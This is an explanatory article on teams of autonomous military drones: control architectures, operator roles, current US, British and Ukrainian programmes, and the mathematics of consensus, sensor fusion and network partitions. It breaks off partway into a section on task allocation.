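# Teams of autonomous military systems: how they coordinate, how they fail and how operators judge them

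## What an autonomous military team is and what is in use today

An autonomous military team is a group of unmanned vehicles or software programs that carry out one mission together and adjust their actions to one another as they go. The members may be aircraft, boats, ground robots or programs running on a server. Armed forces want such teams mainly because trained people are scarce. A drone that needs its own pilot occupies one person, but one person can direct several machines that plan their own routes and divide the work among themselves. As of December 2026, Ukrainian units use group-control software at the front, while British and American teams are mostly still in trials. Much of what newspapers call a swarm is not a team in this sense.

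An autonomous system is a vehicle or program that chooses its own actions towards a set goal without step-by-step human commands. For example, a quadcopter is autonomous if it plots its own path when ordered to search a wood, but not if a soldier steers it through video goggles. Two or more autonomous systems form a team when they adjust their actions to one another to complete a shared mission. A swarm is a team, usually a large one, that a person commands as a group and that coordinates mainly through exchanges between its members. That person, the operator, sets the goals, supervises and can intervene.

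There is no agreed number at which a team becomes a swarm, and the British Army uses the word for a group of eight aircraft. Dstl, the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, quotes Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters, who defines true swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups".

Launching many drones at once does not make them a team. News reports routinely describe a Russian attack with hundreds of Shaheds, cheap one-way attack drones of Iranian design, as a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian defence news site, instead classes a mass launch along pre-programmed routes as a large salvo. Drones can also follow synchronised flight plans without communicating with each other, which may look like teamwork from the ground. In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bomber bases thousands of kilometres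 from the territory it held, using 117 small drones it had positioned deep inside Russia. Planners had spent eighteen months coordinating targets, timing and logistics, and the drones did not work as a group.

One way to tell a team from a salvo is to watch what the remaining drones do after one goes missing. In a team, another drone changes course and takes over the missing drone's job, while in a salvo the others fly on as before and the job stays undone. An outsider needs flight tracks or software logs to see this, and armed forces rarely publish either.

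### Central, leader-based and distributed control

A computer decides which vehicle does what, and teams differ in where that computer is. Suppose four unmanned aircraft, A to D, are searching a valley for a lost patrol. The operator has split the map into sixteen squares and wants a photograph of each, so every aircraft gets four. Something goes wrong after each aircraft has photographed two of its squares, leaving eight still to photograph.

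Under central control, a computer at the ground station collects every position and photograph and sends each aircraft its orders. Because it has all the data, it can calculate a good plan for the whole group and give the operator a single view of the mission. If C crashes, the station stops receiving its reports, waits for a set time and assigns C's two open squares to the other aircraft. The team loses C and any photographs it had not yet sent. If only C's radio fails, the station can't distinguish the failure from a crash. It risks having two aircraft photograph the same ground if it reassigns the squares, and having none do so if it waits. Losing the station, or the radio path to it, is the worst failure because all four aircraft then have only their last orders. They can finish their own squares, but if one later crashes, nothing reassigns its remaining work.

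Leader-based control moves the calculation onto one of the aircraft, say A. The operator needs a link only to A, and the other three need to reach only A, which is probably much closer than the ground station. Losing B, C or D has about the same effect as before, but if A is lost, the team loses both its planner and its contact with the operator. Designers therefore include a rule for replacing the leader, for instance that the next aircraft in alphabetical order takes over. The rule works after a crash but can fail after a partition, a break in communication that splits a team into groups unable to reach each other. If a ridge cuts A and B off from C and D, C stops receiving messages from A and B and takes over as leader. A is still leading too, so both aircraft assign the same eight squares of the valley.

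Under distributed control, every aircraft carries its own copy of the map, marks squares off as messages arrive and picks its next square by a rule that all four share. The search continues if any one aircraft crashes. When C stops sending messages, its neighbours mark its squares as open and one of them goes there. A partition still causes duplicated work. When the ridge separates the two pairs, each pair treats the other as lost and photographs all eight remaining squares. Each aircraft flies to four squares instead of two, so the rest of the search takes about twice as long and uses about twice the battery. When the pairs meet again, they have to merge two maps that no longer match. The operator also has no single place to check the state of the whole mission.

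Distributed control can also require far more communication. A ground station controlling *n* vehicles needs *n* links. If every vehicle communicates directly with every other, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or 6 for four vehicles, 28 for eight and 300 for twenty-five. Designers usually avoid this by having each vehicle exchange messages only with its neighbours, which pass them along. This uses less radio time, but messages take longer to reach the far end of the group.

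Real teams mix these arrangements, and the label on the software does not determine what a team can survive. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes, from the company's own account, a test in which a V-BAT drone relayed radio messages from the air while software called Hivemind kept several Hornet drones in formation and accepted changes to the mission during the flight. Shield AI, an American company, makes both the V-BAT and Hivemind. If all the messages in such a team pass through the relay aircraft, losing it cuts the other members off from one another, even if each can plan for itself.

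### What the operator decides

How much a team computes for itself is separate from how much a person must approve. An operator may approve each action before it happens, which engineers call being "in the loop". An operator may instead be "on the loop", supervising vehicles that go ahead unless stopped. Or the operator may set the goals and leave every later choice to the software.

In practice, these roles differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator is busy, asleep or cut off, an action that needs approval does not happen, but an action the operator can only veto goes ahead. A veto therefore requires a working link and enough time to use it. If the link fails, the operator's role is reduced to setting goals, unless the designers have programmed the vehicle to stop or go home when it loses contact.

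An operator can have a different role for each decision a vehicle makes. In the valley, the operator might let the software choose the order of the squares, keep a veto over flights near a village and insist on approving any drop of supplies. US combat drones also divide decisions this way. *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing* (Taylor, 2025) reports, from Anduril's statement, that when the company began flying its YFQ-44A jet in 2025, the aircraft followed its mission plan and controlled its own flight while an operator stayed on the loop. A year later, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave one YFQ-44A only broad tactical instructions, which the onboard software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Firing a real weapon would still need a person's authorisation, as Chip.pl's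 *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (2026) points out, and legal rules on human judgment in the use of force bear on that decision.

The Polish article also lists what the US Air Force did not disclose about the F-22 flight: the range of the link, its delays, how often the pilot intervened, and how much each added aircraft increases the pilot's workload. Without the number of interventions, "goals only" describes how the Air Force designed the test, but is weaker evidence of how little help the aircraft needed.

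### From Perdix to the present programmes

As early as October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake in California. Each weighed 290 grams and could fly for about twenty minutes. The group had no leader, and its software kept the drones coordinated as others joined or dropped out. In the same decade, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran two programmes for harder settings. CODE developed software for unmanned aircraft that had to cooperate over poor or jammed communications under one person's supervision. OFFSET aimed at swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots that a small infantry unit could use in a city. Most current military trials involve far fewer machines, probably because the aircraft are heavier, faster and more expensive, and mistakes have worse consequences.

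### Ukraine: group control for front-line supply

The best-documented use outside a test range is logistics. On 6 November 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) described a system that already carries cargo to positions at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes for the whole group that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS, which Russian jamming would disrupt. The operator sees all of them in one interface and can switch between them with a click. A person takes manual control only for the last minutes of the mission.

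People choose the destination and fly the final stretch, while the software plans the route and flies the long middle section. The ministry does not give the number of drones, but it reports that the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, the "Da Vinci Wolves", doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the system. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the ministry published neither the starting figure nor the losses, and the increase could also have come from the battalion receiving more drones that month.

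It is less clear whether the drones form a team in the strict sense. The ministry says one system calculates the routes for all of them, which fits central control, and does not mention drones exchanging tasks in the air. This may not matter much for supply runs, because an operator who can launch several aircraft and land them in turn has most of the benefit even if the aircraft never communicate with each other.

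### LUCAS: combat first, collaboration later

The American LUCAS drone has been used in combat, but the public record does not show it fighting as a team. LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is a one-way attack drone modelled on the Iranian Shahed-136. The Arizona company SpektreWorks builds it for around $35,000 apiece. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that the drone was first used in combat during the strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026. People chose the operation's targets, which included air defences and missile launch sites. The article calls the drone autonomous but gives no launch count and describes no coordination between drones, so on this evidence its first use counts as a salvo.

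Software for collaboration came later. In May 2026 Shield AI announced that the Pentagon had picked its Hivemind software to fly LUCAS drones as a team, and that a single operator would control a swarm in a demonstration that autumn. A Pentagon official was more guarded, telling Defense Daily that the department had taken an "initial step to integrate and assess" the software (*Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy*). Neither the company nor the official said how many drones were involved.

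The Pentagon delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 unmanned surface and underwater vessels to Central Command during 2026, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The same caution applies to these totals, because they do not show how many of the vehicles can adjust to one another in action.

### Britain: eight drones in the hands of soldiers

The British programme is smaller and experimental. Its test bed consists of eight unmanned aircraft, and Dstl reports that the Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with it in field trials that began in May 2026. BlueBear, which is owned by the Swedish firm Saab, and a consortium led by the software company Applied Intuition supplied competing versions. The work focuses on tasks such as reconnaissance and surveillance, and more trials will follow in 2026 and 2027.

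Soldiers command the eight aircraft as a group, which Dstl calls collective control. The Army judged whether the systems could complete representative battlefield tasks. Dstl's announcement gives no success rate and does not describe how the aircraft divided the work or what happened when one dropped out. Dstl also led the project, so it has an interest in calling the result a major step forward. Still, eight weeks with ordinary military operators is a more demanding trial than a single demonstration flight by the maker's engineers, and more likely to expose mundane faults.

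### Collaborative Combat Aircraft: the first formation

The US Air Force is buying unmanned jets to fly beside crewed fighters under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. It has awarded separate contracts for the aircraft and the autonomy software, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Because the contracts are separate, much of the news about how the aircraft behave comes from a software company.

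On 26 October 2026, the programme's aircraft flew in formation for the first time, with Hivemind in control. Shield AI announced the flight on 9 November. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* quotes the company as saying that multiple aircraft also carried out "collaborative beyond-visual-range counter-air tactics", meaning manoeuvres against aircraft too far away to see. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, called the formation "multi-ship".

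Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft flew or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which summarises the Defense News coverage. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in the Greek aviation magazine article *FQ-44A Fury*, reports two Anduril FQ-44A jets over the Nevada Test and Training Range. A formation needs at least two aircraft, so two is a safe lower bound. The software kept the formation and flew the coordinated manoeuvres. A machine-written summary above the Greek article mentions an operator on the ground who gave general instructions, but the summary carries a warning about inaccuracies and is weak evidence.

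Earlier jet tests were no larger. Shield AI flew two Firejet target drones together in 2024, with all the computing on board. Its president, Brandon Tseng, said the company flew two because of its budget and test objectives, and could as well have flown 4, 8, 16 or 32. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, later reported a demonstration in which Hivemind flew two BQM-177A targets. A test with two aircraft has only one pair to coordinate, so it cannot show what happens in a larger group, which can split up and divide the work in many ways. Tseng may still be right that the algorithms have no built-in limit.

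Weapons have been tested separately. The YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, after earlier checks in a simulated environment confirmed that it carried out operator commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. General Atomics' competing YFQ-42A did the same in November. Both designs are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) reports plans to buy more than 150 aircraft from this first generation before the end of the decade. UA.News reports a longer-range goal of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, within a fleet of 1,000. The Air Force has therefore committed to production while teaming is at the stage of first flights.

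The US Army also tested coordinated drone strikes and unmanned ground vehicles in a live-fire demonstration in Germany in November 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*).

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It is meant to spread autonomous systems through the armed forces faster than the normal purchasing process allows. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the interim effort, Project Agincourt, in which Owen West and the Navy SEAL Max Strasiser will spend a year preparing for the command. Troops, engineers and companies are to develop systems together in short cycles, and the Pentagon will decide which systems to expand based on exercises and, "when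 possible", combat.

The command does not exist yet, but ExecutiveGov reports that it should be operational by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* calls it a concept and explains that the president can create the command and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need new law. A Senate committee has drafted its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with narrower purchasing authority. Neither proposal specifies how many vehicles the command would have or settles what machines may decide. The plan to test in combat matters more for the near future, because some of what is learned about how teams fail would come from live operations.

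### Who has flown a swarm in combat?

Alex Fink, US chief executive of the Ukrainian-American software company Swarmer, told the news agency AFP that the company had deployed early swarm technology in combat since April 2024. In AFP's report, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, he described two ways of using it. In one, the software brings several drones to an area and human pilots then engage the target by hand. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Fink said the technology was not ready to judge what counts as a valid target and that the company did not want it to do so. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that the software also helps determine which drone is best placed to continue a mission, given its location, payload and chances of survival. They say it has supported more than 100,000 combat missions.

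That total is roughly 110 missions a day over two and a half years, which would make the technology routine. Yet Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP in the spring of 2026 that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief, described projects that were growing but not large-scale. The most likely explanation is that "supported" is used broadly. A mission may use Swarmer's software for navigation, or with a couple of drones, without redistributing tasks in flight. Fink and Westlake do not break the number down, and the company, which is listed on Nasdaq, has reason to prefer the large figure.

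Militarnyi's analysis takes a middle position. It finds elements of real swarm behaviour in Swarmer's Styx system, because the drones can distribute roles, react to losses and adjust their routes without a separate human command for each decision. But it puts the scale at three, eight or perhaps twenty-five drones, not hundreds. This seems the most defensible reading of the Ukrainian evidence. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law develops other kinds of drone autonomy, disputes the importance of swarms more than the facts about them. He called swarms "totally overhyped" and argued that navigating, selecting targets and carrying out an attack matter for every drone, whether it flies in a group or alone. He too has a product to sell, but his objection is fair, since drones that cannot navigate under jamming gain little from exchanging data with each other.

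Russia makes a larger claim with less evidence. In July 2026 the state news agency TASS reported on an article in *Military Thought*, the Russian Defence Ministry's magazine. According to the article, groups of Geran-2 drones, the Russian version of the Shahed, use AI to divide the roles of scout, decoy and attacker. It also cites cases in February 2026 in which 20 to 30 of them overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400 per cent. TASS does not define overload or explain how it was measured. Militarnyi finds that individual Shaheds generally follow assigned routes and that no public evidence shows hundreds of them redistributing missions after losses, though some decoys may serve as radio relays.

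Even if the overload figure were accurate, it would not show whether the drones acted as a swarm. Thirty drones that arrive together will strain a defence that can handle eight, whether or not they exchange messages, and planners can assign scouts and decoys before launch. Evidence of a swarm would have to come from the drones' behaviour in flight, such as a drone with another job turning aside to replace a scout that has gone down.

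## How vehicles reach agreement over unreliable links

The aircraft in the valley search could take over a lost member's squares only because they exchanged messages. Battlefield radio links often fail because hills block them, interference corrupts the data or opponents jam them. Over a link that works only part of the time, a team can still bring its members' values for a speed or a position close together, but no exchange of messages can make two members certain that they will act at the same moment.

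### The two generals problem

Suppose aircraft A and C share a radio channel that is getting noisy, and A's software picks a better one. They will lose contact if only one of them switches, so A sends C the new channel and a time for both to switch, 10:00. That message may get lost, so A should not switch until C confirms it. The confirmation may also get lost, which would leave A on the old channel, so C should not switch until A acknowledges the confirmation. The acknowledgement may get lost too, so it needs its own confirmation, and so on.

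*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes the two generals problem, in a version that goes back to Gray in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may be captured. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals can never be sure that they will attack together.

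The proof is by induction on the number of delivered messages. With none, the second general never learns of the plan. Now assume that *k* messages are too few, and suppose that *k* + 1 were enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Under the plan, either both generals attack or neither does, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Since zero messages are too few, no number of messages is enough.

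Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to the common knowledge that a guaranteed joint attack requires. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. After the first message C has the plan, and after the reply A has evidence that C has it, but C has no evidence that the reply arrived. *Common knowledge revisited* restates the general theorem that nothing can become common knowledge over an unreliable link unless it would have done so without any messages.

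The theorem rules out certainty, but agreement can still be very likely. If the channel loses one message in ten at random and A sends five copies, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000, so A could reasonably switch without waiting for a reply. This calculation doesn't hold under jamming, because a jammer that blocks the first copy will probably block the other four.

Engineers can also avoid the problem by loading a timetable of channel changes into both aircraft before launch, so that the switch needs no messages. The timetable can't respond to events in flight, though, and the two clocks will differ slightly. Alternatively, engineers can program an aircraft to return to the old channel and try again if it receives nothing on the new one for ten seconds. If a lost message leaves the aircraft on different channels, they then lose contact for ten seconds instead of losing the link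 entirely.

### The consensus rule

Much of what a team has to agree on does not require everyone to act at once. Four aircraft that travel together need a common speed, but small differences for a few seconds do little harm. They can use consensus, a procedure in which members reach a common value by repeatedly exchanging and adjusting their own values. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give the basic rule:

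d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the value held by vehicle *i*, and the sum runs over its neighbours, the vehicles it exchanges messages with. Each vehicle moves its value towards its neighbours' values, and the value changes faster when the difference is larger.

A computer applies the rule in rounds. In each round, a vehicle subtracts its own value from each neighbour's, adds up the differences, multiplies the sum by a small step size and adds the result to its own value. The step size must be less than one divided by the largest number of neighbours that any vehicle has. Suppose A, B, C and D form a line, each exchanging messages only with the vehicles next to it, and their planned speeds are 10, 12, 16 and 22 metres per second. With a step size of 0.25, the speeds after one round are 10.5, 12.5, 16.5 and 20.5. The average is still 15, because each link adds to one vehicle's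 value exactly what it subtracts from the other's. After enough rounds, all four speeds are very close to 15, although no vehicle has collected them all.

The rule depends on every member following it. If one vehicle keeps its value fixed, the others gradually adopt that value, which is useful when that vehicle is meant to lead. If two vehicles hold different fixed values, the team never agrees. Members that report false values can cause similar failures.

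### Speed and delay

The time a team needs depends on which vehicles have links to each other. Engineers record this in the Laplacian matrix, which has one row and one column for each vehicle. The diagonal gives each vehicle's number of neighbours. Elsewhere the entry is −1 for two vehicles with a link and 0 for two without. For the line of four it is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
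| **B** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If *L* is this matrix and *x* is the list of all the values, the rule for the whole team is d*x*/d*t* = −*Lx*. Any disagreement in the team is a mixture of a few basic patterns, the eigenvectors of *L*. Each pattern keeps its shape as it fades. Its eigenvalue λ sets the rate, so a fraction e^(−λ*t*) of the pattern remains after *t* seconds.

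The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and corresponds to all values being equal, with no disagreement to fade. The second-smallest, λ₂, corresponds to the disagreement that fades most slowly, so it sets the speed of agreement. When the vehicles are linked in a line, this disagreement is mainly between the two ends, because information has to pass between them through the vehicles in the middle. When a partition splits the team, λ₂ also becomes 0, and the difference between the two groups' averages never fades.

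Delay sets a second limit. *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (Olfati-Saber and Murray, 2004), funded by the US Air Force and DARPA, studies a team in which every message takes the same time τ to arrive. Each vehicle compares the values it receives from its neighbours with its own value from when those messages were sent. The team reaches the average if and only if τ is less than π/(2λₙ), where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix.

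The limit exists because late corrections overshoot. If B is still speeding up to close a gap that closed half a second ago, it ends up too fast, and its neighbours respond to that half a second late as well. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue receives the strongest corrections, so its oscillations are the first to stop dying out and start growing once the limit is passed.

The next table applies the two formulas to four vehicles with unit gain, so a difference of one unit from one neighbour changes a vehicle's value by one unit per second. The third column gives the time the slowest pattern takes to shrink to 1 per cent of its starting size, assuming no delay.

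| Arrangement | Eigenvalues | Time to reach 1% | Delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line (3 links) | 0, 0.586, 2, 3.414 | 7.9 s | 0.46 s |
| Star, one vehicle in the middle (3 links) | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 4.6 s | 0.39 s |
| Ring (4 links) | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 2.3 s | 0.39 s |
| Fully connected (6 links) | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 1.2 s | 0.39 s |

The fully connected team agrees almost seven times as fast as the line but tolerates less delay. At a delay of 0.42 seconds, the line would still settle, while the speeds in the fully connected team would swing further and further apart. More links therefore speed up agreement but reduce the tolerance of delay. The arrangement of the links also matters, since the star has no more links than the line but tolerates less delay. For this reason, Olfati-Saber and colleagues advise against networks in which some members have very many neighbours.

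The trade-off is less severe if designers can change the gain. Reducing it by about 15 per cent in the fully connected team raises the delay limit to 0.46 seconds, the same as for the line, and the team still reaches agreement nearly six times as fast as the line does. Radio traffic is a stronger argument against many links, because a crowded channel can lengthen the delay.

Links between distant members speed up agreement the most. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated a group of 100 members with 300 links. The group agreed more than 22 times as fast when some of the links connected randomly chosen members as when everyone communicated only with their nearest neighbours. With only nearest-neighbour links, the group needed 1,000 links to reach a similar speed. Aircraft can't easily use long-distance links, since distant members are the hardest to reach by radio.

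Real vehicles also have inertia, which the basic rule ignores. In another example from the same work, with both inertia and a delay, a stable formation became unstable when one vehicle began to use its position relative to one more member. An extra link can therefore destabilize a formation even if the data it carries are correct.

A team can reach agreement even if its network is never fully connected at any single moment, according to a 2003 theorem by Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse that Olfati-Saber and colleagues cite. It is enough that the links that work at some point during each successive period would together connect the whole team. In the line, A and B might have contact in the first second, B and C in the next, and C and D in the third. If this keeps repeating, the team still agrees. With the theorem's version of the rule, however, the team may not agree on the average. The final value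 lies between the lowest and highest starting values and depends on the order in which the links worked.

### Combining sensor reports without counting them twice

Teams also have to combine what their members observe, usually by taking a weighted average that gives more weight to more accurate reports. *State Estimation* (2026) explains this with two thermometers that read 23 and 27 degrees. If they are equally accurate, the best estimate is 25. Otherwise, the weights depend on each thermometer's variance, which is its average squared error. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the error. If the first thermometer has a third of the second's variance, it gets three times the weight and the estimate becomes 24.

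Combining independent reports also makes the result more certain. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the variances of two reports, the variance *P* of the combined estimate follows from 1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂. Suppose two aircraft in the valley each locate the lost patrol along a road with a standard deviation of 100 metres, which is a variance of 10,000 square metres. Combining their reports gives a variance of 5,000 square metres, or a standard deviation of about 71 metres.

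This is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose only A sees the patrol and sends its estimate to B and C, which both forward it to D. If D's software treats the two messages as separate sightings, it also calculates 71 metres, even though both messages come from A's single sighting. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, makes the same point with two reports of variance 1. Combining them gives a variance of 0.5, which is justified if the reports are independent but not if they are copies.

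The error grows if messages keep circulating. After D has counted A's sighting ten times, the calculated standard deviation is 32 metres while the true one is still 100, and the estimated position has not moved. An aircraft that searches two standard deviations to each side would cover 63 metres each way instead of 200, and its chance of finding the patrol there would fall from about 95 per cent to 47. D's software would also give new evidence too little weight. If B now sees the patrol for itself, its sighting should get half the weight in the average, but it would get one eleventh.

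The simplest remedy is to label each sighting with its origin and discard repeats. This works as long as members forward raw sightings, but once B merges A's report with its own and transmits only the result, D can no longer remove A's part. Labels also miss errors with a shared cause, such as a faulty map that two aircraft both use to measure positions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, members exchange only what each new measurement adds to the existing estimate, and that engineers keep checking whether real errors are larger than the calculated uncertainty allows.

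If nobody knows how far two estimates overlap, a team can use covariance intersection, a method by Julier and Uhlmann. It replaces the sum in the formula with a weighted average:

1/*P* = ω/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/*P*₂

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that gives the smallest uncertainty. For two reports with a variance of 10,000 each, the combined variance is 10,000 whatever the weight, which is correct if one report is a copy of the other. The method never overstates the team's certainty, provided the original reports did not overstate theirs.

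The drawback is that the team discards real information. If the two sightings had been independent, 5,000 would have been correct and the team would search a larger area than necessary. When the estimate is a single number, choosing the smallest variance means keeping the more certain report and ignoring the other. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) also describes this problem. The method does better when the reports are accurate in different directions. If one aircraft locates the patrol to within 100 metres east–west and 200 metres north–south, and another does the reverse, covariance intersection gives 126 metres in both directions, a smaller area than either aircraft had alone. The ordinary formula would give 89 metres, which would be justified only if the errors were independent.

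Newer versions are designed to recover some of the loss. Split covariance intersection, the subject of *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), separates out the part of each error known to be independent and combines that part in the ordinary way. *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) applies the discount only to quantities that both robots estimate, so data held by only one robot keep their full weight.

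### Waiting or acting when the team splits

During a partition, no rule can bring the separated groups into agreement, because no messages pass between them. Each group has to wait for the link to return or act on the information it already has. This is the choice described in the CAP theorem (consistency, availability and partition tolerance), under which a system has to give up either consistency or availability during a partition. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) describes consistency as agreement on the values of shared variables, and availability as the ability to respond when something reads or changes them.

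Which one to give up depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the valley search, both pairs should probably keep taking photographs, because photographing a square twice wastes only time and battery. But if the team is checking a road for a supply convoy and each pair has covered half, the pair in contact with the operator should not report the road as clear until the other pair's results arrive. Once the convoy has driven in, it can't undo that decision. One team may therefore need both rules, and its designers have to assign one to each kind of decision before launch.

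The software also has to decide when a partition has begun, but an aircraft can detect only that messages have stopped. *Circumventing the CAP Theorem with Open Æthernet* (2026) notes that brief link faults and overloaded queues can look like partitions to software. A short fade in the signal can split a healthy team if an aircraft waits only one second before acting alone, but a five-minute wait wastes five minutes of battery whenever the split is real.

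*Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) treats this trade-off as a matter of degree by replacing the partition with a measured delay. If messages take five seconds to arrive and a decision must not rely on data more than two seconds old, an aircraft has to wait about three seconds before it decides. If it cannot wait, it has to accept data that are five seconds old. A longer delay means a longer wait or older data, and a partition is the extreme case, in which the delay has no limit. Designers can therefore set how old the data may be for each task. Two aircraft flying close together need fresh positions, while a search map can be a minute old.

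Some teams can use a majority rule, under which only a group with more than half the members may change shared decisions. Two groups can't both have a majority, so they never make conflicting changes. But if four aircraft split into two pairs, neither pair may change a shared decision. Losses can cause the same problem, since two survivors from a team of five have no majority even if they are in perfect contact.

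Vehicles that have acted separately must reconcile their decisions once they are back in contact. *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a method in which each group of robots keeps its own shared record while it is cut off and submits its votes when it reconnects. The records then match again, a property called eventual consistency. The paper argues that this does not degrade the robots' work. That is plausible for a search, where merging two maps only means combining the squares each group has photographed. It is doubtful where the groups have taken conflicting actions, such as each assigning the last spare battery to a different vehicle.

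Merging position estimates takes more care than merging marks on a map, because both groups still hold the sightings from before the split, and adding their estimates together would count those sightings twice. *Decentralized State Estimation via a Hybrid of Consensus and Covariance intersection* (2016) explains that simple averaging no longer gives trustworthy estimates once a disconnection has left the members with different starting information. Covariance intersection does give trustworthy estimates, but repeated use overstates their uncertainty, so the paper combines it with ordinary consensus.

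### Recent work on jammed and intermittent links

Control theorists usually treat jamming as a denial-of-service attack, in which messages fail for stretches of time. Their proofs typically assume limits on how often and how long the attacker can block the links, since a permanent block would partition the team. *Resilient Angle-Constrained Formation Control and Localization Under DoS Attacks (Extended Version)* (2026) covers vehicles that keep formation by the angles between them, and *Distributed Resilient Fixed-Time Control for Cooperative Output Regulation of MASs* (2026) covers teams in which some links carry messages in only one direction. An opponent has no reason to stay within the assumed limits, and the proofs don't apply if it exceeds them.

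Experiments with real robots have mostly dealt with gentler interruptions. In *CoCoPlan* (2026), the robots plan both their tasks and when to communicate. Four ground robots in an office finished 11 tasks in 537 seconds with only five communication events. A mixed team of two aircraft and four ground robots completed 12 tasks in 248 seconds in a simulated disaster. These results are good evidence that a team can do useful work without constant contact. But the robots could choose when to reconnect, and jamming would prevent that.

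Vehicles can also move in ways that keep them connected. *Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) describes a way to plan routes that keep a team connected whenever feasible. In the test, eight very small quadrotors crossed a cluttered indoor space of 10 by 6 metres and stayed connected where they could. The test showed that the routes work, but because a central computer did the calculations and sent commands to all the aircraft over Wi-Fi, it did not show that the aircraft could plan routes over a failing network. *HECTOR* (2026), a system for coordinating robot fleets under human supervision, corrects missed updates if the links return often enough, but it can't coordinate robots across a network that stays disconnected.

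Vehicles can also coordinate without messages. *Perception-Aware Multi-UAV Implicit Coordination in the Wild* (2026) calls the communication network a single point of failure and has each drone locate the others with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. All the drones follow the same movement rules, so they can fly through a cluttered area together without radio contact, and jamming would not affect this. However, a drone's sensors cover only part of its surroundings, and it cannot tell from a neighbour's position which squares that neighbour has already photographed.

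## How a team divides its tasks

The operator in the valley search gave each aircraft four squares. An even split works badly if one aircraft starts next to most of the squares or has half the battery of the others, and any plan made before launch goes out of date when a vehicle drops out. Some teams therefore do their own task allocation, which means deciding which vehicle does which job and in what order. A central computer with data from every vehicle can often find the best division. Vehicles can also bid for tasks among themselves without a central computer, but the result may be only about half as good, and lost messages can leave one job done twice and another not done at all.

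### The allocation problem

The problem consists of a list of vehicles, a list of tasks and a score for each pairing. The score *s*ᵢⱼ measures how useful it would be for vehicle *i* to do task *j*. It usually depends on the importance of the task, the distance and the vehicle's equipment. If *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 when vehicle *i* gets task *j* and 0 when it does not, the team wants the largest possible value of

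Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ

No task may go to more than one vehicle, and vehicle *i* may take at most *L*ᵢ tasks, a limit that reflects its battery or cargo space.

Suppose two vehicles have to search two areas, A and B, and each has time for only one. Their scores are:

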